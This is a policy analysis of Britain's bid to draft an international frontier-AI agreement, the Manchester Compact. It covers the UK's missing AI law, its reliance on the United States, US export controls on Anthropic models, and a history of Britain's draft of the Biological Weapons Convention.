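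## Can Britain lead on rules it has not enacted at home?

Britain has no law on frontier AI. The Labour Party promised one in 2024, but Burnham said in November 2026 that international principles should come first. Britain can host talks and write a draft without such a law, because states often negotiate first and legislate afterwards. But under the Manchester Compact, other governments would be asked to control AI developers in ways that British regulators cannot, which makes Britain less convincing as the compact's author.

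### The promised law

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two weeks after the election, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, committed the government only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". None of the roughly 40 bills it announced was about AI. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would come in 2025 to make developers' voluntary promises legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

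The government did not introduce a bill. After the Paris summit of February 2025, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, said the bill's absence and the refusal to sign the summit declaration were together an "apparent watering down" of Britain's position, according to the law firm Wiggin. Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption* noted that ministers were still promising statutory guardrails for the most powerful systems. By June, the press reported that Kyle wanted a larger bill that also dealt with copyright, and that the bill would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. In October, in evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told an inquiry that even the consultation had reportedly been delayed, and that the government meant the bill to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". The government's wish to stay close to the United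 States also contributed to the delays.

The new session began in 2026, but *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (Heaton, 2026) notes that there was still no bill by that September. By then ministers had a different argument. In February Narayan, the AI minister, said the government preferred to look for particular harms and fill any gaps in the law, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Onwurah asked whether the government had finished the review of gaps MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan had not seen one that covered AI as a whole, and could name one gap his department had found, concerning chatbots and online safety. Kyle had planned to change AISI's institutional design, but Narayan saw no reason to.

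At the same hearing, Narayan welcomed a shift in international talks away from the "super long-term risk" discussed at Bletchley and towards harms that people already experience. Nine months later the prime minister warned MPs about AI that builds better AI. The evidence had changed quickly, so ministers had good reason to change their minds, but a foreign negotiator could reasonably wonder how long the new view will last. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government was still struggling in October to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

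### Two committees and a late reply

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill on 14 September 2026. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee calls the existing law "patchy and confused" and objects that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. British regulators cannot test an AI system before its release or block one that seems too dangerous, according to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

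*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations, including a single regulator with the power to punish companies, duties that increase with the level of risk, and prior approval for some high-risk systems. Most of the committee's report is about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions, which the Manchester Compact barely covers. But a regulator without the power to examine recruitment tools before release would also be unable to examine frontier models.

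The government missed its 14 November deadline to reply to the committee. Three days later, in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), a group of organisations and experts complained to Burnham about the silence. Business Quarter reported that the response came on 20 November and stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. This was a weak answer, because the committee had complained that those regulators lack powers and that nobody coordinates them.

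In 2026 the Commons business committee published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on frontier AI. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model, require incident reports or halt a deployment. It thought Britain might need both new legislation and an international convention on AI safety, since neither would be enough alone. It also invited evidence on how Britain could secure such a convention in 2027.

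Burnham wants the international agreement first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill. The next general election must take place by August 2029. If ministers wait for the Manchester summit, they will have less than two years to keep a promise their party made in 2024.

### What the cyber bill covers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest Britain has to an AI law in progress. It updates the 2018 security rules for essential services, such as health, energy and drinking water, and extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. A service that suffers a serious attack must give a first notice, then send a full report within 72 hours. These duties apply to the hospital or power company under attack, but not to the developer whose model helped the attacker, who has no duty to report anything.

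Ministers tried to extend the bill in October. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could deal with loss of control and how organisations could report near misses. An amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gave it the modest purpose of helping the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with the details left to later regulations. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the amendment as a much wider power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and punish those that refuse.

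Both descriptions could be right, since ministers often take broad powers for a narrow purpose. But even on Smith's reading, the bill covers a developer as a supplier to an essential service, for example when an energy company uses the developer's model. A model that a company uses only to build its next one is not supplied to any such service, so it would probably fall outside the bill. AISI worries most about this case. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the challenges of AI, Business Quarter reported.

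Another of the government's changes would restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States), according to Telecompaper. That leaves out 12 of the G20's 19 member countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and South Korea. If the restriction applies to AI incidents, Britain would need to change its own rules before sending most G20 governments the warnings its compact calls for.

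### What the gap costs a drafter

The EU and California already have frontier AI laws in force. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of large general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's law took effect in January 2026.

| | EU | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from developers | Required for the most capable models | Required from frontier developers | Voluntary |
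| Official access to models | The Commission can evaluate them | No general right, but large developers must disclose any use of outside evaluators | Voluntary, through AISI |
| Power to stop a model | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it | None, though courts can impose fines | No general power |

Governments that have passed such laws can offer wording from them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and California sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. Both figures are crude, but companies and their lawyers have already argued over them and had to apply them. Britain has no such threshold in law, so it will have to borrow wording or propose definitions that no company has yet had to follow.

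Britain also cannot require the openness it wants other countries to secure. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the new principles, Burnham could only describe his conversations with them, according to Byrne's transcript. Burnham suggested that independent experts might be embedded in the AI labs, but no British law obliges the labs to admit them.

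Some peers want ministers to have emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Without such a power, Britain's guardrail on human control depends on companies agreeing to stop. The gap may also limit what Britain can sign. In September, Britain stayed out of the Finnish-led declaration, which called for mandatory steps before a model's release (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). British law has no general requirement for such steps, so signing would have increased the pressure for a bill.

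### The treaty Britain signed in 2024

Britain has already signed a binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the convention in May 2024. It requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain, the United States, the EU and seven other states signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

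Britain took part in the negotiations as a member, alongside the EU and non-European states such as Canada and Japan. The main dispute was over whether the treaty's main obligations should cover private companies. Press reports during the talks listed Britain among the governments, led by the United States, that wanted companies left out. Under the compromise, each country can either apply those obligations to companies or address the risks companies create by other means. The treaty also lets countries exempt national security and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use, so it does little about the dangers the Manchester Compact is meant to address.

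Britain has not ratified the convention. In February 2026 Narayan told the human rights committee that there were "no significant obstacles" but that the programme of work was extensive. How far Britain would apply the treaty to private companies was still unresolved. The November letter to Burnham asked the government to ratify.

No other signatory had ratified the convention by February either, according to a committee member at the hearing. Britain normally brings its law into line before it ratifies a treaty, because a treaty does not change British law until Parliament legislates, and ratifying earlier could put the country in breach at once. That caution doesn't fully explain the delay. Two years is a long time to prepare if existing law is nearly sufficient, as Narayan suggested. If it isn't, ratification depends on the same kind of legislation that the government has postponed. Either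 way, other governments have some reason to doubt that Britain would carry out a new AI agreement quickly.

### The case for negotiating first

Britain has no AI law to defend, whereas EU negotiators have good reason to steer any text towards the AI Act, because their companies already bear its costs. Britain can take an incident-reporting deadline from California and an inspection power from the EU without amending a statute of its own. This fits Burnham's assurance to MPs that Britain has no "monopoly on the wisdom". No other country's law is an obvious standard either. Alex Sobel, the chair of the human rights committee, thinks that no country's approach to AI is yet fit for purpose.

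Strict national rules could also lead companies to withhold their products. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. Even if the AI Act caused the entire four-point gap between Britain and the EU, the loss looks tolerable, unless the delayed or withheld models were the most useful ones.

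Climate policy is the best British example of leading with a domestic law. The Climate Change Act of 2008 set a legal target of cutting emissions by 80 percent from 1990 levels by 2050, with interim five-year limits and an independent committee to check progress. Other countries borrowed from it, and New Zealand modelled its 2019 law on the British one. British negotiators could show that they were asking others for something their own Parliament had accepted. But the Copenhagen summit failed a year after the act passed, so the act was not enough to produce an agreement. Its influence also took more than a decade to grow, and Burnham has far less time than that.

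Austria wrote the first draft of the 1997 landmines treaty and had a national ban in force from January of that year, before the final negotiations. Britain, which was only joining, could wait for the text. It signed in December, passed its Landmines Act the following July and ratified within days. But a drafter does not always legislate first. Britain circulated its draft of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1969 and did not pass the Biological Weapons Act until 1974.

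A drafter does not strictly need a domestic law, but the biological weapons precedent is weaker for AI. A government could keep most of its promise on biological weapons by not making any, and Britain had ended its own offensive programme in the 1950s. The AI compact is mainly about what private companies do, so Britain cannot set an example through its own restraint, and it cannot guarantee that companies will comply unless Parliament gives somebody power over them.

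Burnham could pursue both a law and an agreement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes a narrow bill on frontier AI that would leave thresholds, tests and reporting formats to a competent authority. Such a law could let officials demand incident reports now and adopt the details agreed in Manchester later. If there is too little time to pass one, the government could at least publish a draft bill in spring 2027. Other G20 members could then see which duties Britain was prepared to impose on companies and reuse the wording.

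## Does Britain's closeness to the United States help or hinder it?

Britain's ties to the United States should at least get American officials to consider the Manchester Compact, which matters because most of the companies it would cover are American. But the American government can also cut off the models and deals that British AI policy depends on, and it has already done so. This makes Britain less convincing as a neutral drafter. Britain has voted differently from the United States on AI at the UN, but mostly when it had little to lose.

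### The written agreements

The closest working tie is between the two countries' AI testing institutes. In April 2024 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institutes would align their methods, jointly test at least one public model, share information and exchange staff. Later that year they tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI together before release. But the memorandum created no legal rights, so Britain could not use it to demand access when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AISI in September 2026.

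The Technology Prosperity Deal is broader and has had more trouble. Keir Starmer and Donald Trump signed it on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. On AI, the two governments planned joint research, closer cooperation between their testing institutes, and policies that favour innovation and exports. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time.

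The deal is not legally binding, and under its terms its start depended on progress with a separate trade agreement. The United States suspended it in December 2025. American officials were reportedly frustrated with British food standards and with the digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American companies. The two sides planned more talks for January 2026. The compact faces a similar risk, because the suspension shows that Washington will hold up cooperation on AI over an unrelated dispute. Washington could also hold up cooperation in other areas over a dispute about AI.

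Even less is public about the AI defence partnership that Burnham announced at the UN in September 2026. Stan notes that Burnham gave no detail beyond its purpose, protecting critical national infrastructure. The partnership could involve anything from sharing warnings about attacks to using American models to defend British networks.

Britain and the United States formalised their intelligence sharing in the UKUSA Agreement of 1946, which grew into the Five Eyes alliance. This sharing probably helps Britain know more than most governments about how hostile states use AI. But by long practice, a government needs the consent of the country that supplied intelligence before passing it on. British negotiators may therefore know facts that support a clause but be unable to show them to Brazil or Indonesia.

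### American models and chips

The export control of June 2026 was the hardest test so far of Britain's closeness to the United States, and that closeness did not win Britain early relief. Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 9 June. Within days the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to them, after officials reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Downing Street lobbied the White House for a British exemption (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). When the American government eased the ban a fortnight later, it did so for some "trusted" American companies (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*).

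*What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) asked whether the country was ready to be cut off from the latest technology. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) argued that Britain could not rely on its allies, and that it should fund its start-ups better and build more of the technology itself. This advice is reasonable, but following it would take far longer than the year Britain has before the Manchester summit.

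Britain depends on American computing as well. In 2025 its competition regulator found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the British cloud market. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, uses more than 5,000 chips from the American company Nvidia. The American government has not threatened to restrict access to these services or chips, but a prime minister would have to consider that it might before starting a serious quarrel over AI.

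The G7 may offer allies more dependable access to American models. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported on 18 June that the leaders were working on a "trusted partners" scheme, and the timing suggests that allies wanted such access after the export control. No public text seems to set out what a partner would have to promise. The most likely conditions concern security, such as protecting models from theft and keeping them away from rival states. If so, Britain would be helping to decide which countries to exclude from the technology while asking the whole G20 to agree on rules for it.

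### Did Britain join the AI Opportunity Partnership?

Britain very probably signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership in June 2026. The State Department was hosting the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure supplies of the chips, minerals and other inputs that AI needs, and 35 governments signed the statement there, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) names Britain as a member of the group, and *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (Middle East AI News, 2026) reports that all the members signed.

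That report is weak evidence because it says the group has 35 members. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said it had 24 members and 35 signatories, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The best evidence would be the State Department's own list of signatories. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported on 26 June that the list had been published.

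The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is short and not binding. Its signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment", more private investment, and joint exports of AI technology. They do not mention loss of control, incident reports or outside testing. The text does not rule out provisions on these subjects, and a British drafter could cite its reference to "secure and trusted" AI to support them. An American negotiator could just as easily cite the passage on growth to oppose any duty that slows a release.

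In August the press learned that State Department officials had drafted a letter telling all 35 signatories that they could not also belong to China's rival framework, though the draft did not name China. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026). Kazakhstan had prompted the letter by joining both groups. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed "camp-based confrontation" (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026).

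The Manchester Compact would not be a rival framework in this sense if the United States joined it. But if Washington refused and Britain went ahead with a group that included China, American officials could tell Britain to choose, as they planned to tell Kazakhstan.

Many other countries also belong to these groups. Nine of the G20's 19 member countries, including Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, are in Pax Silica, as is the EU. In November Britain, India, Japan and South Korea were among nine countries that signed a further declaration with the United States on protecting AI technology and infrastructure, according to Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

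In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far, and reports criticism that it is unfocused and centred on the United States. Membership is unlikely to discredit Britain with the other G20 members that have joined, which make up about half of the G20. It will matter more to those that have not, such as China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa.

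### Washington's position on global rules

American policy on global AI governance has changed almost completely since 2024. That March the United States proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and Britain was one of more than 50 countries that backed it in the EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UN General Assembly Resolution* (2024). At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted in EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). The American delegation presented this rejection as a route to "real AI sovereignty" for other countries, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

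The administration took the same position to the G20. Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, hosted a meeting in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September, and a White House official said beforehand that the United States would urge members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, observes that this is an argument about procedure. Washington offered no rules of its own and asked the other members not to set up bodies that could write them.

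Three weeks later Trump rejected any global scheme in his speech at the UN. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which put the White House at odds even with Xi Jinping, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

Trump's tone softened in November. Early that month, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In these remarks Trump was more open to the idea that AI is dangerous, but he did not withdraw the objection to international bodies.

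The American government does not seem to have responded publicly to the Manchester Compact in the days after Burnham announced it. The Miami summit on 14 and 15 December will probably give the first indication, since the leaders must decide there whether to endorse the American position on new institutions.

Britain and the United States have more room for agreement than the speeches suggest. None of Burnham's four guardrails needs a new international body. National authorities could receive incident reports and pass them on, and national institutes could test models, as the American one already does. Trump's task force has told developers to report security incidents. Britain could meet the American objection to institutions by writing every duty as something a government does at home. It would still have to deal with Trump's broader objection to any global scheme, and the "single set of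 global principles and standards" that Burnham spoke of at the UN sounds very much like one.

### What closeness could buy

The best argument for closeness is that somebody has to persuade Washington to join an agreement, and Britain is better placed than most countries to do it. British testers know their American counterparts, officials from the two countries share secrets, and the two governments were planning a defence partnership on AI even while they disagreed about global rules.

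There is some evidence that the Trump administration can be persuaded to change its position. It dropped its request that developers keep unreleased models from AISI. Britain had plainly wanted this change, though no public evidence shows whether British lobbying caused it. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) also reported divisions within the administration over AI policy at the time of the North Carolina meeting. A close ally has a better chance than a distant government of finding the officials who would support a compact and learning what they need from it.

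Early conversations also help with the wording. If drafters ask American lawyers which phrases would require Senate approval, they can avoid a last-day problem like the one over "shall" at the Paris climate summit. British negotiators could also use Trump's condition about China. A rule that applied equally to Chinese and American developers would not leave the United States behind, so Chinese participation is a selling point in Washington.

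Closeness to the United States also gives Britain better evidence on which to base a draft. Britain has tested more unreleased frontier models than almost any other government, because American companies trusted it and their government usually did not object. A more neutral country, such as Switzerland or Brazil, would have to write a draft with much less knowledge of what the models can do.

### A veto before the first draft

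Every G20 member can object to a text, so the United States would have a formal veto whatever its relations with Britain. Closeness would also let it object before other members had seen the draft, because Britain would naturally show its text to Washington early. If American officials disliked a clause, British officials could remove it quietly, and the other members would never know it had existed.

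This could be hard to distinguish from ordinary diplomacy, because every competent drafter consults the main parties in advance. Consultation becomes a problem when one party has much more influence over the drafter than the others do. The United States could respond to an unwelcome clause on incident reports by delaying AISI's access to the next model, or by leaving the technology deal suspended. It would not need to threaten either, because British ministers can see the risk themselves.

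Other governments may distrust a draft written this way, as they did the leaked Danish climate text of 2009, even if it contains nothing improper. Chairs are rarely neutral, though, and governments can accept a biased one if its aims are clear. But Britain would need to keep its distance from Washington, as France did from the EU when it chaired the 2015 Paris climate talks. That is harder for Britain because it depends on American companies for the models it tests.

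### Where the two governments have parted

The record on AI since 2023 is mixed.

| Date | Text or decision | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | American-led declaration on military AI | Proposed it | Endorsed it |
| March 2024 | First UN General Assembly resolution on AI | Proposed it | Backed it |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Refused |
| Late 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Voted against | Voted in favour |
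| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the UN's scientific panel on AI | Voted against | Did not oppose it |
| September 2026 | Norwegian and Finnish initiative on AI control | Stayed out | Stayed out |

The two texts from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence about Britain's independence from the United States, because many other governments backed them too. Wang reported that 45 countries joined the military declaration, including France, Germany and Japan. The New Delhi declaration is also weak evidence, since China signed it.

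The UN votes are better evidence. More than 150 countries supported the resolution on autonomous weapons, and the United States was one of a handful that opposed it. When the General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI, only the United States and Paraguay voted no. Britain did not follow Washington in either case. But neither vote imposed a duty on an American company, and Britain was in a large majority both times. Voting against the panel would have isolated Britain more than quarrelling with Washington.

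The Paris refusal is evidence for the opposite view, especially when Britain is compared with other American allies. Australia and Canada signed the statement, according to Computer Weekly. Both belong to the Five Eyes and depend heavily on American technology, so the intelligence alliance did not force Britain to refuse. Canada has shown that a close ally can disagree publicly with Washington about AI. It also joined the Norwegian and Finnish initiative, and signalled before the North Carolina meeting that it would argue for public trust and safety alongside innovation.

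Outside AI, Britain has accepted a real setback in its dealings with the United States at least once. It kept its digital services tax through the 2025 trade talks, although the tax was among the complaints behind the suspension of the technology deal. The tax raises several hundred million pounds a year, so the Treasury had its own reason to keep it. It is much less certain that any minister would defend a clause on incident reporting as firmly.

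Britain has also joined an arms treaty that the United States opposed, while protecting the alliance. In 2008 it dropped its objections to a ban on cluster munitions. Britain and other American allies had insisted on Article 21, which lets parties keep working with the armed forces of countries outside the treaty. A British draft of an AI agreement could include a similar clause, such as one letting members keep buying and testing models from a country that had not joined. But such a clause would make it easier for the United States to stay out.

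### What would count as evidence of independence?

Speeches about Britain being an honest broker are poor evidence, because Britain could make them whether or not it was one. The following evidence would be more persuasive, and other governments could check most of it.

- **Miami.** If American officials propose a sentence against new AI institutions, Britain argues against it in the talks or asks for an exception. Accepting it would suggest that Britain had given up part of its own negotiation before its presidency began.
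- **The zero draft.** All G20 members receive the British text on the same day, and it contains at least one duty that Washington has resisted, such as sending incident reports to other affected states.
- **The published record.** The government releases the text of the defence partnership and the terms of any "trusted partners" scheme, so that others can see what Britain has promised.
- **Access to models.** Parliament gives AISI a legal right to test models sold in Britain. A developer could still keep a model off the British market, but an informal request from Washington would no longer be enough to stop a test.
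- **A signature without the Americans.** EconoTimes describes a joint statement, hosted by the Dutch government and still open for endorsement, that asks UN members to explore an international institution for AI. It is probably the text of the Norwegian and Finnish initiative. By signing, Britain would be supporting an idea that the White House has told the G20 to reject.

The zero draft is the most important of these because it would show what Britain was willing to put in writing, but it is also the easiest to misread. A draft that the United States likes may reflect good diplomacy or Britain giving way early, and outsiders could tell which only by comparing it with what Britain had asked for before. The government plans to announce its priorities for the presidency in early 2027, according to EconoTimes. If it published detailed aims for the compact then, before consulting Washington on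 the wording, other members could compare the draft with those aims.

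## How did a British draft become the Biological Weapons Convention?

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best evidence that Britain can write a global security treaty as well as host talks about one. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and submitted a draft in 1969, and the convention opened for signature in 1972. But the final text was based on a Soviet redraft, and the United States and the Soviet Union left out the provision British diplomats valued most, an automatic investigation whenever a state reported a biological attack.

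### Splitting the subject in two

Until 1968, diplomats had mostly treated chemical and biological weapons as one problem. According to Tuzmukhamedov's introduction for the UN's legal library, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 began as a ban on poison gas, and Poland suggested adding biological methods. The Protocol banned only the use of these weapons in war, so states could still make and store them. Some states, including Britain and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to retaliate with them, as a defence minister acknowledged in Parliament (Hansard, 1968).

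Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’*, reconstructs what came next from UN documents and from *Britain and Disarmament*, John Walker's history based on government files. British officials first thought of expanding the Protocol, but any discussion of chemical weapons quickly turned to the wars then being fought. The United States, which had not joined the Protocol, was using tear gas and herbicides on a large scale in Vietnam. Egypt, which had joined, was using gas in Yemen, and neither superpower wanted to raise Egypt's use of it. The idea of handling biological weapons separately seems to have first come up at a meeting of British and American arms control officials in October 1967. Nothing in the British archives explains how it became government policy.

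Negotiators had just finished the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the government wanted a new disarmament project. Hansard records that in July 1968 Fred Mulley, the minister responsible for disarmament, told MPs that chemical and biological weapons should be a priority for the next round of talks. Officials then had to decide who would investigate an alleged attack. An early Foreign Office paper suggested the World Health Organization, but the health minister advised that this would breach the organisation's constitution, so Britain proposed a panel of experts under the UN instead.

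The United States strongly opposed any treaty without verification, a way to check that states were complying, and warned Britain that it would feel obliged to attack such a treaty. British officials thought strict verification was impossible. As a compromise, Britain agreed to circulate a discussion paper rather than a draft treaty, and the United States agreed to accept a UN study of chemical weapons. Britain added that public concern at home would force it to submit a draft the following year anyway.

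Mulley presented the four-page paper on 6 August 1968 to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating forum in Geneva co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. Other delegations welcomed the paper but worried about the split and about how a new agreement would affect the Protocol. Britain had made the second worry worse by dwelling on the Protocol's defects. According to a letter from a scientist at the National Institute for Medical Research (1969), Hope-Jones, the Foreign Office official who did most of the drafting, conceded the following May that this had been a tactical mistake and agreed that the next text should stress what the Protocol had achieved.

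### The draft of July 1969

Britain waited for the UN study and tabled its draft convention on 10 July 1969. Article I banned biological warfare. Article II banned acquiring and possessing the weapons, along with research aimed at producing them, and gave states three months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use.

The complaints procedure in Article III was the most original part of the draft. A state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could send its evidence directly to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without delay and report to the Security Council. Mulley argued that the investigation could be automatic because the victim would let investigators onto its territory. Complaints about secret production, or about an attack on another state, had to go to the Council first, since the accused government might refuse access. Under Article IV, the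 parties declared that they intended to help the victim if the Council concluded that an attack had taken place.

Britain attached to its draft convention a draft Security Council resolution that would have given the Secretary-General authority in advance to investigate attacks. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, but the advance authority would have prevented them from blocking individual investigations. Any of them could still have vetoed the resolution itself, or any action the Council wanted to take on the findings.

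On 26 August Britain tabled a revised draft, with a clause to protect existing obligations under the Protocol and a reference in the resolution to the right of self-defence. Zanders suspects that the reference to self-defence came out of private talks with the Americans. The forum had by then gained new members and been renamed the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, but attachment to the Protocol was still strong. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, was one of the few countries that had recently broken the Protocol, yet its delegate recalled at that day's meeting that it had been among the first ten to join.

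### Twenty months of deadlock

On 24 November 1969, the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a General Assembly resolution in favour of a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, according to the United Nations record. Their case was reasonable, because armies had used gas on a large scale and some were still using it, so a ban on biological weapons alone dealt with the less urgent half of the problem.

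The next day President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons on its own. This meant closing a very large programme, which *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (Wright, 1990) describes as a network of laboratories, test sites and production plants that had grown through the 1950s and 1960s. Nixon also endorsed the aims of the British draft but asked for clearer safeguards. His announcement removed the main American reason for opposing the draft, because the United States had already accepted the risk of disarming alone and had little to lose by signing a treaty it could not verify.

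Britain's definition still left out toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, because it covered only agents that cause disease by infection. Sweden suggested adding toxins in April 1970, and the United States proposed an amendment in June. Britain accepted the amendment in July, according to NZPA-Reuter's *GERM WARFARE Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment*, and a second revision followed on 18 August.

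A week later twelve non-aligned governments, among them India, Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria, insisted that negotiators deal with chemical and biological weapons together. The General Assembly commended their approach in December 1970, as the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971) notes. The vote was 113 to none, with two abstentions. So more than two years after Mulley's paper, most governments had formally backed the opposite of what Britain was proposing.

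### The superpowers take over the text

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft treaty covering only biological weapons and toxins. Their delegate told the committee that they still wanted to eliminate chemical weapons as well, but were now ready to accept this as a first step. The delegate did not explain the change. The most likely reasons are the American renunciation of biological weapons and the improving relations between the two superpowers. There is little sign that British arguments persuaded the Soviet government, but Britain had kept a separate treaty on the agenda until the Soviet Union was ready for one.

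The Soviet text banned having biological weapons but not using them, on the reasoning that a state without them could not start a biological war. A state could take a complaint to the Security Council "for its consideration", so the Secretary-General had no role and the permanent members kept their veto.

British diplomats tried to get their own clauses back in. In April Lord Lothian, a Foreign Office minister, called automatic investigation the most important deterrent anyone had proposed, because with it no state could seriously hope to use a banned weapon undetected. Nigeria preferred the British procedure because it avoided the veto. The Netherlands wanted experts to establish the facts before the Council made any political judgement, and Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Sweden had also supported separating the two.

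The co-chairmen reached agreement, and on 5 August the United States and the Soviet bloc tabled separate but identical drafts. The text, in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971), omits the British draft's ban on use, investigation by the Secretary-General, and clause on helping victims. Britain refused to sponsor it, according to a Financial Times headline of 6 August listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. Four days later, Ambassador Henry Hainworth told the committee that this was "a less ambitious objective".

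On 24 August Morocco revived one of the British ideas by proposing an article on humanitarian help for states endangered by a breach, and a version of this appeared in the revised treaty of 28 September. Other members won improvements too. The September text added the words "never in any circumstances" to the commitment not to make or keep the weapons, which ruled out stockpiling them for retaliation.

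Britain was one of the twelve sponsors of the September version. In November another minister, Joseph Godber, told MPs that the text "stems directly from a Soviet redraft" but covered much the same ground as the British original (Hansard, 1971). He called it the best available compromise and warned that trying to renegotiate the wording could put the treaty at risk.

The General Assembly approved the convention on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States became its depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty and receive the documents of states joining it. Having three depositaries made it easier for states that many governments did not recognise, such as East Germany, to take part. The same three governments were already depositaries of the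 Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the role does not show who drafted the convention.

### The two texts compared

| Subject | British draft, 1969–70 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Banned by Article I | No express ban, but Article VIII preserves the Geneva Protocol |
| Research | Banned if aimed at producing weapons | Not mentioned, but Article I bans development |
| Existing stocks | Destroy or convert within three months | Destroy or convert within nine months |
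| Reported attack | Secretary-General investigates at the victim's request | Security Council may investigate |
| Suspected production | Complaint to the Council, which may ask the Secretary-General to investigate | Consultation, or complaint to the Council, which may investigate |
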